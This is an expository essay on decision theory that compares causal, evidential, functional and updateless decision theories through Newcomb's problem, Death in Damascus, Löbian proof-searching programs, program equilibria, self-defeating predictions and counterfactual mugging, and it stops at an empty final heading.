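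Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph showing which facts depend on which, x what the agent has observed, and V the value of the outcome. The expression do(Z = z) means that the agent sets Z to z in its model, recalculates everything that depends on Z, and leaves the rest alone. E is the expected value. The two theories choose the act a that gives the highest value of:

- CDT: E(V | do(act = a), x)
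- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

To evaluate an option, causal decision theory supposes a change in the agent's physical act, while functional decision theory (FDT) supposes a change in the output of a mathematical function, the agent's own decision procedure applied to its present inputs. FDT's formula refers to FDT itself, but this is harmless because the agent can use a variable for the output before knowing its value.

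In the pseudocode, causal decision theory sets `act` to 1 or 2 and leaves `forecast` unchanged. FDT sets the return value of `agent(problem)`, which changes both `act` and `forecast`. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, returning 1 therefore has an expected value of $990,000 and returning 2 has an expected value of $11,000, as in evidential decision theory.

Evidential decision theory and FDT disagree when a correlation has another source. Yudkowsky and Soares use a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory advises against smoking because it would be evidence that the agent has the lesion. The lesion does not run or model anyone's decision procedure, so under FDT the probability of cancer is the same whatever the procedure's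 output, and smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking. FDT would likewise allow Nozick's young man to become an academic.

Yudkowsky and Soares also criticize how a causal decision theorist imagines alternatives to her choice. Suppose she has taken both boxes against a perfect predictor and found $1,000. She says that if she had taken only the opaque box, it would have been empty. This means imagining that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake at exactly the moment she acted. If she is a program, it means imagining that one function would have returned two different numbers for the same input.

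They argue that this habit can harm an agent even when nobody rewards one choice over another. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted where the man will be and will go there. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo for $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Let q be his probability that Death will go to Damascus. Under causal decision theory, staying is worth (1 − q) × 1,000,000 and fleeing is worth q × 1,000,000 − 1,000, so the better option is worth at least $499,500 whatever q is. For $1, he can buy a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide would give him a 50% chance of survival, but under the theory this is worth only 500,000 − 500 − 1 = $499,499. He therefore doesn't buy the coin, and he is certain to die.

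A causal decision theorist can point out that she never *believes* the predictor will err. She says only that it would have erred if she had acted differently, much as Lewis says that a law would have been false. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she doesn't believe the predictor will err, but object to using such suppositions to make decisions. Her defence works better for Newcomb's problem than for the coin, because she can't complain that Death rewards irrational people. He kills everyone he can predict, and anyone can buy the coin.

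### If the same computation had given a different output

FDT has its own difficulty with impossible suppositions. Suppose a program's decision procedure f returns b on input x. Topper observes that to evaluate another act c, the program has to work out what would happen if f(x) were c. But f(x) being c is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not equalling 7336.

FDT requires supposing that the function itself has a different value, which is true in no possible world. Lewis's small miracle does not provide this supposition. A stray electrical fault on Friday could make the machine at the boxes output 1 instead of 2, but it would leave Tuesday's run unchanged. Causal decision theory already uses that kind of supposition.

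Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. They add that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions of this kind, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's output changed.

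The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring. A mathematician who assumes a conjecture is false wants to derive a contradiction, because that proves the conjecture, but a program evaluating an act must stop before it reaches the contradiction and decide which consequences to draw and which to ignore.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of avoiding the problem by asking what would happen if the agent used a *different* decision procedure. The predictor has studied the procedure the agent actually uses, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that procedure behaved differently, which raises the original question again.

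Their formula takes the graph G as given, so it leaves the question open. There are methods for working out a causal graph from observation and experiment. They know of no such method for the dependence between a function's output and everything else, and they describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

In a fairly simple case, the predictor does not run `agent` but a shorter program that has agreed with it in every test so far. If both programs carry out the same reasoning in different words, then had `agent` returned 1, the shorter program probably would have too. If they have agreed by accident, it probably would not have. Many cases fall in between, and nobody can experiment by changing the value of a function and watching what else changes. One-boxers defend choice under prediction with a comparison to two calculators, which works well because everyone agrees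 that both calculators are doing the same sum.

Defenders of FDT may accept this if their agents get richer. Topper suggests choosing between theories by how well they maximize expected utility, whatever their metaphysics. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz sees the same intuition driving Yudkowsky and Soares's work, that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, and he rejects it. But even someone who accepts this standard needs a graph to work out what FDT recommends.

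### Five dollars or ten

A program might try to do without such a graph by proving what follows from each act. The LessWrong post that wrote Newcomb's problem as code proposes one such program, which *Controlling Constant Programs* credits to Vladimir Slepnev. The program can read its own code and the code of `world`. It searches, up to a length limit, for proofs of statements of the form "if `agent` returns A, then `world` returns U". It then returns the A paired with the largest U it has found.

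In Newcomb's problem, `agent` can prove from the code of `world` alone that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to $1,000, so it returns 1. *Controlling Constant Programs* notes that this is odd. A control problem normally specifies how the outcome depends on something we can vary. Here `world` takes no input, so its output is one fixed number, yet `agent` controls that output from inside the program.

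In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Once a program has returned 1, the statements "if it returned 2, it got nothing" and "if it returned 2, it got a billion dollars" are both true. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that his program's proofs therefore give no clear meaning to what would have happened if it had acted differently.

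The danger arises when a program designed to get as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10, a choice that should be trivial.

```
function world():
    return agent()

function agent():
    search for a proof that
        if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and
        if agent() = 10 then world() = y
    if some proof has x greater than y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Let S be the statement that if `agent` returns 5 then `world` returns 5, and if `agent` returns 10 then `world` returns 0. The second half looks plainly wrong, since taking $10 yields $10. But the program can prove S:

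1. Suppose the search finds a proof of S. Since 5 is greater than 0, `agent` returns 5.
2. Then `world` also returns 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because `agent` does not return 10.
3. Therefore, if S has a proof that the search can find, S is true. The program can establish this much by reading its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, holds that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. A version of the theorem covers searches with a length limit, as long as the limit is generous enough.

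So the search finds a proof of S, and the program takes $5. The proof contains no error. The program takes $5 because it has proved S, and S is true because the program takes $5. The program could also prove that taking $10 leads to $10. Together with S, this implies that the program does not take $10, which is correct.

A similar problem arises with probabilities. Suppose `world` pays $1,000 if `agent` returns 1 and $5 if it returns 2. The same commenter on Slepnev's post imagines a program that is 99% confident that returning 1 leads to $1 and that returning 2 leads to $5. It returns 2, and both statements turn out to be true, so checking its beliefs against what happens cannot correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out a related weakness in evidential decision theory. If an agent is certain that she will take $1 instead of $100, she gives taking $100 a probability of zero. The theory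 then cannot evaluate that option, and she takes the $1.

Slepnev's own program avoids the mistake in the simple case because it compares all the proofs it finds instead of acting on the first bad comparison. It finds the proof that taking $10 leads to $10. It cannot also prove that taking $5 leads to more than $10, because it would then take $5 and get only $5, so its logic would have proved something false. It therefore takes $10. The program cannot work this out in advance, as an outsider can, because it would have to prove that its own reasoning is consistent. It could still go wrong if it found a useless proof about $10 and reached its length limit before finding the good one.

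*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* adds a rule called playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether its logic proves that it will not perform some act, and if so, it performs that act at once. Suppose the logic proved that taking $10 leads to $0. Since it also proves that taking $10 leads to $10, it would prove that the program does not take $10. The rule would then make the program take $10, so the logic would have proved a falsehood. A sound logic proves no falsehoods, so the program will never find a useless proof that taking $10 leads to $0.

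The rule resembles Levi's condition that each option must be a serious possibility, and it guarantees this by making the program take any option that a proof rules out. But the program must determine whether such a proof of any length exists. It does this with a halting oracle, an imaginary device, impossible to build, that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

Another approach is to make the program act at random once in a while, so that no act has a probability of zero. If it occasionally takes $10 by chance, it will see that $10 is better than $5. Newcomb's problem is harder for such a program. Suppose each call to `agent` has an independent 1% chance of returning the opposite of what the program worked out, and the program compares the average payoff when it returns 1 with the average when it returns 2. If it normally works out that it should return 1, the predictor's call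 returns 1 99% of the time, even when a slip makes the call at the boxes return 2:

- when it returns 1: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- when it returns 2: 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000

Returning 2 looks $1,000 better, so the program switches to returning 2, and its average payoff falls to about $11,000. If both calls shared the same slip, they would still agree, and returning 1 would look $999,000 better. The effect of the random acts therefore depends on whether the predictor's copy has the same randomness.

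Random slips may also cause problems. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a cosmic ray very occasionally makes an agent do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check. Suppose she can take either $1 or $100, and almost always takes $1, so that she takes $100 only when a ray has hit her. Under evidential decision theory, she should keep taking $1, because taking $100 would be a sign that she needs the check.

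### An agent that may be the simulation

Some one-boxers think causal decision theory can recommend one-boxing without supposing that a function has a different value. If the predictor runs `agent` on exactly the same input, the program can't use that input to distinguish the predictor's run on Tuesday from the run at the boxes on Friday. In the predictor's run, returning 1 causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box.

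Let s be the program's probability that it is the predictor's run. Returning 1 instead of 2 then changes the expected winnings by

s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000,

which is positive if s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. With one run of each kind, s might naturally be one half, and returning 1 is then $499,500 better. Weber's agent took one box for much the same reason, because she thought there was some chance that her choice could still affect the contents.

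The argument requires the simulated agent to care about the money that the real one will get. If it cares only about what happens to itself, it gains nothing by filling a box that it will never open, so it will take the $1,000 in the clear box. A program that aims to make `world` return a large number meets this requirement, but Anna might not.

The predictor must also run the program, or one similar enough that the agent might be that program. A predictor could instead prove from the code that `agent` returns 2. The program would then run only once, and an agent that knew this would know it was at the boxes.

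Even when the predictor runs the program, the causal reason to return 1 can disappear. Suppose the predictor runs `agent` three times and goes by the majority. The program should now assign a 75% probability to being one of the predictor's runs. But causal decision theory holds the other runs fixed, and the predictor's other two runs agree with each other, so changing this run alone would never change the majority. Returning 1 therefore gains nothing if this is one of the predictor's runs, and loses $1,000 if it is not. The theory again recommends returning 2, although the predictor is no worse at forecasting.

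Being unsure which run it is also does not help a causal decision theorist when neither run affects the other's reward. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two psychological twins in separate rooms, each of whom must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whichever twin the agent is, defecting causes her to get $1,000 more, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, and the twins get $1,000 each. FDT recommends cooperating, because both twins compute the same function. The simulation argument gives a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box in some versions of Newcomb's problem, but it is not a general substitute for FDT.

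### Programs that read one another

The twins face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect. Drescher's talk uses these payoffs to the first player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $99 | $0 |
| Defect | $100 | $1 |

Drescher argues that two players who are both good at solving such problems should cooperate, since each can expect the other to reach the same answer. He admits that his argument assumes ideally rational players who know that they are both ideally rational, and that he knows of no fully satisfactory treatment of less rational players.

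The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way to cooperation that makes no such assumption. Instead of choosing an act, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

```
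function match(other_code):
    if other_code is identical to my own code: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If both players submit `match`, both programs cooperate and each player gets $99. If one player submits any other text, the other player's `match` defects, so the player who switched gets $1 if her program defects and $0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

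A causal decision theorist can accept every step of this. When she chooses a program, she treats the other player's program as fixed, but not its action, because it will read her code. Her choice therefore causes the other program to cooperate or defect. If she expects the other player to submit `match`, she should submit it too. If she expects a program that always defects, the best she can get is $1. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the players still need a reason to expect `match` from each other.

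Submitting code is a precommitment that the other side can check. Schelling's buyer and seller failed to make a sale when each posted a binding offer before seeing the other's, because each had committed to a fixed price. `match` instead commits its player to a response to the other program. Two players can submit `match` at the same time and still cooperate, since neither program acts until it has read the other.

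`match` compares text, so if one player adds a comment to her program, the two texts differ and both programs defect, even though the comment does nothing. A player could attach a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to think of them all in advance. If each program instead ran the other to find out what it does, the first would run the second, which would run the first, and so on forever.

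A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two such programs with different code play each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. Both programs can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove that both cooperate. Each player gets $99 through the same reasoning that led a program to take $5 instead of $10. Against a program that always defects, the flexible program finds no proof of cooperation, provided the logic is sound, so it defects and gets $1.

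Once the players have submitted their programs, the programs' acts are part of the players' environment. If one player has submitted `match` and then learns that the other's copy contains an extra comment, she can predict that both programs will defect and that each player will get $1 instead of $99. She would prefer her program to ignore the comment, but she can no longer change the program.

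## When the agent learns the prediction or tries to defeat it

Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast from Anna until she has chosen. If it had to tell her first, it might be unable to give a correct forecast, even with a perfect copy of her and unlimited time to study it.

Election forecasts have a mild form of this problem. Suppose turnout will be 70% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published forecast lowers turnout by a quarter of the forecast figure, because people who expect a high turnout think their own votes matter less. A pollster who predicts 70% and keeps the forecast secret will be right. If she publishes it, turnout falls by 17.5 points to 52.5%. She can still publish a correct forecast by allowing for its effect. If she publishes 56%, turnout falls by 14 points, from 70% to 56%.

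When people will hear a forecast of their own behaviour, the forecaster has to find one that remains true after they have heard it. Fourny (2017) calls this a fixpoint problem in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*.

### The contrary agent

Sometimes no such forecast exists. Suppose Bruno has to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he always picks the number after the one he is told he will pick, or 1 if he is told 10. If the predictor says 5, he picks 6, and if it says 6, he picks 7. Even if the predictor knows this, it cannot announce a correct number, though it can announce 5 and correctly write 6 on a slip of paper that Bruno never sees.

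An agent can act contrary to a prediction without having free will, or even a mind. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with two lights that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given "red". A simple deterministic program could do this. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks whether a person could adopt the same policy towards forecasts of their own acts, and expects most readers to think that nothing would prevent it.

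The philosopher Michael Scriven started the modern debate in 1965 by imagining a contrary person with the same information and abilities as the predictor. This person works out the forecast himself and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must yield either a false forecast or none at all.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, think this confuses what the information implies with what the predictor can correctly print. Suppose a person must choose 0 or 1 and always chooses the opposite of what the predictor prints. The predictor prints 0 whenever it cannot find a forecast that would come true. An observer outside the universe, who affects nothing in it, can work out that the predictor will print 0 and the person will choose 1. The predictor can work this out too, but it cannot correctly print 1, because the person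 would then choose 0.

Let P be the printed forecast and A the person's act. In a deterministic universe, the initial state and the laws fix both. A correct forecast also requires P to equal A, and nothing guarantees that the two fixed values will match. If the act depends on the forecast, so that A = f(P), the predictor needs a solution to

P = f(P).

For a contrary person, there is no solution. For someone who ignores forecasts and always chooses 1, the only solution is 1. For someone who always does whatever he is told he will do, whom Rummens and Cuypers call a fatalist, both 0 and 1 are solutions.

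Some of Scriven's critics thought that a predictor could succeed by calculating faster than the person it was predicting. Rummens and Cuypers answer by requiring the forecast to come early enough for the person to respond, since a predictor that waits until the person can no longer change course has hardly made a prediction.

Contrary agents are therefore no evidence against determinism. They do show that if such agents can exist in a universe, no predictor inside it can announce correct answers to every question about the future. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the puzzle has any implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. That seems right about prediction from outside the universe, which Rummens and Cuypers accept, but their claim is about predictors inside it.

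Ismael argues that such predictors face a further limit, which applies even to secret forecasts. In Newtonian physics, a predictor could know about any number of objects and still be wrong because it had missed one, so it would also have to know that its list was complete. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so something that will affect Anna on Friday may be too far away on Tuesday for the predictor to detect. This limit means that no predictor can be guaranteed to be perfectly accurate, but it hardly affects one who is right 99% of the time, since distant events rarely change how many boxes a person takes.

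Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear. For example, someone who learns that a predictor means to manipulate her may decide to prove the prediction wrong. But Rummens and Cuypers do not think freedom requires unpredictability.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, Anna can see whether the million is there before she chooses, so she learns the prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether she should leave the $1,000 behind when she can see the million, but the predictor's rule has to make sense before that question can be settled.

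Anna's policy must specify what she will do if she sees the million and what she will do if she doesn't, so there are four possible policies. The table shows how much Anna gets under each when the predictor is perfect, for three rules for filling the large box.

| Policy | If full, takes | If empty, takes | Filled if she will in fact take one | Filled if she would take one on seeing it full | Filled if she would take one on seeing it empty |
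|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | One | One | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two | Two | Two | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Matching | One | Two | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Contrary | Two | One | No correct filling | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Under the first rule, no predictor can be perfect if Anna follows the contrary policy. She takes both boxes if the predictor fills the box and one if it leaves the box empty, so the prediction is wrong either way, as in the earlier equation with no solution. If she follows the matching policy, she takes one if the predictor fills the box and both if it leaves the box empty, so either prediction is correct, as in the equation with two solutions. The rule then does not determine whether she gets $1,000,000 or $1,000.

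The second rule gives every policy exactly one result. The predictor predicts only what Anna would do if she saw the million. If she is contrary, she would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the large box empty, and she then takes only that box and gets nothing. This does not prove the predictor wrong, because it never predicted what she would do on seeing an empty box. If Anna were a program, the predictor could apply this rule by running her once with a full box as input, even if she never saw a full box in reality.

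The third rule also gives one result for each policy, but it makes the contrary policy the most profitable. Calling the predictor perfect therefore doesn't fully define the problem. A well-posed version must state which situation the predictor considers and how its forecast for that situation determines what it puts in the box. If the rule is about what Anna will actually do, the problem must also state what happens when no way of filling the box is correct and when more than one is.

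### Foreknowledge

When Anna sees that the box is full, she learns what someone predicted from facts about her past. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses agents who instead learn about the future from the future itself, perhaps through an oracle who can see ahead. He calls this foreknowledge and argues that it creates no new problem for causal decision theory.

Suppose the oracle says that a fair coin will land tails, and somebody then offers you a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. If you use the coin's 50% chance of heads to work out what would happen if you bet, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and causal decision theory would recommend a bet that you know you will lose. Gallow argues that the mistake is using the 50% chance in this way. Your bet does not influence the coin, so you should hold fixed that it lands tails, in which case betting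 loses $50.

In another case, Santa has given a toy to either you or your sister and a lump of coal to the other. You have to put a decorative sticker on one of the two wrapped presents, and the oracle says the one with the sticker will contain the toy. Under a theory proposed by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, you should put the sticker on your own present. Under causal decision theory, it makes no difference where you put it, because the sticker does not change what is inside. Gallow imagines that your sister has the sticker and pays $90 to put it on her own present. If you could see inside both presents, you would think she had wasted the money, whether hers held the toy or the coal. This is the two-boxer's argument again, and a one-boxer need not accept it here either.

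In a harder case, a pauper is about to go into battle. He has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour costs his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. The armour may be what saves him, so he can't conclude from the prediction that he doesn't need it.

Suppose he values his life at 10 and his savings at 1, and let c be his probability that he will buy the armour. If he is going to buy it and survive, buying is worth 10, while going without would have been worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he is going to survive without it, keeping his savings is worth 11, while buying would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The expected values are:

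- buying: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c
- not buying: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

Buying is better if c is above 1/5. Under causal decision theory, he should therefore buy if he thinks he probably will, and keep his money if he is fairly sure he won't.

Gallow agrees that advice should not depend on the agent's forecast of his own choice in this way, but he points out that the same thing happens without an oracle. Suppose a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever of two cities she predicted you would visit. Under causal decision theory, you should go wherever you already expect to go. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, the more certain the man is that he will stay, the better fleeing looks. Gallow defends the theory by arguing that the problem is an old one, and he does not claim that the theory has solved it.

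The oracle might also predict the choice itself. Say you can have $1 or $100, and the oracle says you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should take the $100, since the prediction changes neither what you want nor what you would get from each choice. If you take the $1, you cannot excuse yourself by saying you knew you would, because if you had taken the $100, the prediction would have been false and you would not have known it.

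A sensible person takes the $100 whichever announcement she hears, so the oracle's only correct announcement is that she will take it. She would prove the other announcement wrong even if she had no wish to defy the oracle.

The philosopher Reuben Stern instead holds foreknowledge fixed when evaluating each option. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well smoke. Gallow replies that you know your lungs will blacken, but if smoking is almost the only thing that blackens lungs, you don't know that they will blacken whatever you do. Stern's approach also has trouble with the $100. If the oracle says you will take it, you have to evaluate taking the $1 by supposing that you take both the $1 and the $100.

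### Players who foresee each other

Game theory usually assumes that each player treats the others' choices as fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Fourny instead supposes that the players predict each other perfectly, and that their predictions would still have been correct if any of them had chosen differently.

Fourny argues that Newcomb's problem is underspecified because it leaves open what the forecast would have been if the agent had chosen differently. Causal decision theorists assume it would have been the same, while Fourny assumes it would still have been correct, so his agent takes one box.

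For games in which the players choose without seeing each other's moves, Fourny proposes a process of elimination. He assumes that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. He first finds the highest payoff that each player can guarantee whatever the other does, and eliminates every outcome that gives either player less than their guaranteed payoff. He then repeats the process with the remaining outcomes until at most one is left. If one is left, he calls it a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

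In this example from Fourny, Rosa chooses a row and Carl chooses a column. Rosa's payoff comes first.

| | Carl chooses A | Carl chooses B | Carl chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa chooses D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Rosa chooses E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Rosa chooses F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

1. Rosa can guarantee herself 5 by choosing F, and Carl can guarantee himself 3 by choosing C. Only three outcomes give both players at least these amounts: D with A, F with B, and F with C.
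2. Among these three, choosing D is certain to give Rosa 6, whereas F might give her only 5. Choosing A is certain to give Carl 8. Only D with A gives Rosa at least 6 and Carl at least 8.

The Nash equilibrium is F with C, which gives them 5 and 6, so both do better in Fourny's solution. A causal decision theorist will object that if Carl is choosing A, Rosa could get 7 by switching to F. Fourny would answer that Carl would have foreseen the switch and would not have chosen A, because A would then have given him nothing.

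The method also leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With Drescher's payoffs, the first round leaves only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing. Cooperating then guarantees $99 and defecting only $1. But this depends on both players reasoning the same way. Someone who wrongly believes the other player foresees her choice may cooperate and get nothing.

Some games have no solution of this kind. Suppose two friends would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Each gets 4 for going together to their own favourite, 3 for going together to the other's, 2 for going alone to their own favourite, and 1 for going alone to the other's. The first two rounds remove the outcomes in which they are apart. Each friend can then guarantee 4 by choosing their own favourite. The two remaining outcomes each give one friend only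 3, so the next round removes them both.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) applies the same idea to games in which players take turns and can see all the earlier moves. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends it to games in which players may not have seen every earlier move. In both kinds of game, the players know the outcome in advance and still play towards it.

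### Tossing a coin

An agent can also try to make its choice impossible to predict by letting a coin decide. A predictor may know that Anna will toss a coin and still not know how it will land. An ordinary coin may not be random enough, since a very good predictor could work out how she will throw it. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* argues that if an automaton's choice depends on a quantum measurement, a perfect predictor of that choice would violate the laws of quantum mechanics.

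If Anna tosses a coin to decide how many boxes to take, we also need to know what the predictor does when it foresees this. If it fills the opaque box with probability f, her expected payoff in dollars is f × 1,000,000 + 500, which could be anything from $500 to $1,000,500. Nozick stipulates that the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent will randomize, so f is 0 and her expected payoff is $500.

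A coin looks much more useful against Death. The case of the man in Damascus who would not pay $1 for one is a version of a case in Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), where a merchant sells the coin for a small fee. Under causal decision theory, one of the two cities always looks at least as good to the man as a free coin toss, so he never pays for one. But people who use the coin survive half the time, while those who choose for themselves almost always die. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false. Lu sets out this argument in *On Dicing with Death* and defends causal decision theory against it.

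Lu accepts that causal decision theory never recommends buying the coin, but doubts that the man needs to buy it. As the man leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death will be there, so he starts to lean back towards Damascus. In models of deliberation like Skyrms's, he ends up evenly balanced between the two cities. The philosopher William Harper thought that such a person would have become a chance device, equally likely to go to either city. In that case he has no reason to pay for the merchant's coin. He could also toss a coin of his own.

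The merchant's coin is worth buying only if Death can predict the man's own choice but not how the coin will land. Lu asks how this is possible. Records of the man's past would help little, because he has never been in this situation before. Death could simulate his deliberation, but Lu thinks the simulation would get only as far as the point where his reasons for each city balance. The man then picks a city for no reason, so Lu sees nothing that Death could use to predict the pick.

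This last step is doubtful, because something in the man's brain may determine his pick even if he has no reason for it. If he were a program that broke ties by a fixed rule, a copy with the same input would break them the same way. Death could then foresee the man's pick even though the man could not, and only the merchant's coin would be unpredictable to Death.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that makes the direction of her kick random but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first, he watches her movements to work out where she will kick. She should use the gadget as she kicks, because it removes the information he relies on, and causal decision theory implies the same. In the second, he decides which way to dive when she walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks she would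 then gain nothing from the gadget except a scar. Lu suspects that people who favour buying the merchant's coin are imagining the first goalkeeper, whereas Death is more like the second.

But the comparison may not persuade anyone who disagrees with him. Suppose the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary penalties with his eyes closed, but only half of those taken with the gadget. Kickers who use the gadget then score 50 times as often, and a one-boxer would think it well worth a scar. A causal decision theorist would reply that the goalkeeper has already chosen a side, so the gadget cannot make him choose the wrong one.

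Lu concedes that causal decision theorists do badly if Ahmed's case is possible and the man cannot randomize for free. He blames the man's situation, much as two-boxers blame Newcomb's predictor for rewarding irrationality. The excuse is less convincing here because, as Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, Death does not reward irrationality.

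## Acting as if one had committed earlier

Someone who first hears of Newcomb's predictor when she sees the boxes never had the chance to buy a device like Anna's. Some decision theorists think she should still do what the device would have made her do. This follows from Meacham's cohesive decision theory and from updateless choice, which Wei Dai and others developed on the forum LessWrong.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

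Updateless choice has four steps:

1. List the situations the agent might have found herself in, including her present one.
2. List the policies that cover those situations.
3. Work out the expected utility of each policy, using the probabilities she had before she observed which situation she is in.
4. Find the act that the best policy assigns to her present situation, and perform it.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that acting as if one had committed earlier works even for everyday choices. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. If she goes by her old probabilities, it seems she should order avocado. Abram Demski, who defends updateless choice, replied that a policy can depend on what she learns, and that the best policy from the start was to order whichever sandwich she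 turned out to prefer.

Say she originally thought it 60% likely that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other 6:

- always avocado: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4
- always hummus: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6
- whichever she prefers: 10

She therefore orders hummus, as anyone would. Updateless choice leads to unusual acts only when what the agent would do in one situation affects what she gets in another, usually because someone has predicted her choice.

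Functional decision theory (FDT) is updateless in the same sense. In its formula, the observation x is an input to the agent's decision procedure, but unlike in causal decision theory, the agent does not use x to revise the probabilities of the outcomes.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor who never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

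| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is much better than a policy of refusing. But Omega only asks for money from people who have already lost the toss, and paying can only make them $100 poorer. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but in Nesov's scenario you first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

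An updateless agent pays, but under causal decision theory you should refuse, because the only effect of paying is that you lose $100. You should also refuse under evidential decision theory, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. You already know how the coin landed, so paying would not be good news about anything.

She would pay even if Omega were a poor predictor. Suppose it is right with probability r. On heads, someone who would pay gets the $10,000 with probability r, and someone who would refuse gets it by mistake with probability 1 − r. The paying policy is better if

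0.5 × 10,000 × r − 50 > 0.5 × 10,000 × (1 − r),

which means r > 0.505.

One reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. Only two lottery tickets are left, one of them wins $10,000, and you are out when the seller calls. Your friend Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. It seems right to repay him, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. However, you also want to keep Bob's friendship and have him do the same again, and it is unclear whether he would have withheld a winning ticket from someone who would not have repaid him for a losing one. Omega's case lacks these features, so it is harder to see why you would owe Omega the money.

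The case for paying seems stronger in a symmetrical version, where Omega asks the agent for $100 however the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who always pay are certain to gain $9,900, while those who always refuse get nothing. But this version gives her a reason to pay that doesn't depend on updateless choice. Paying after tails is strong evidence that she would have paid after heads, so an evidential decision theorist pays too. Nesov's version offers no further prize once she has been asked to pay, so this reason doesn't apply there.

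Nesov adds that we may suppose the coin is deterministic, so that tails was always going to come up and Omega was never going to hand over $10,000. The expected gain of $4,950 then reflects only what you did not know before the toss. It can still be a sensible basis for a bet, just as people can sensibly bet on a coin that has already landed under a cup. But they bet before they see the coin, while Omega asks for the money after you know it landed tails.

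### Which earlier standpoint

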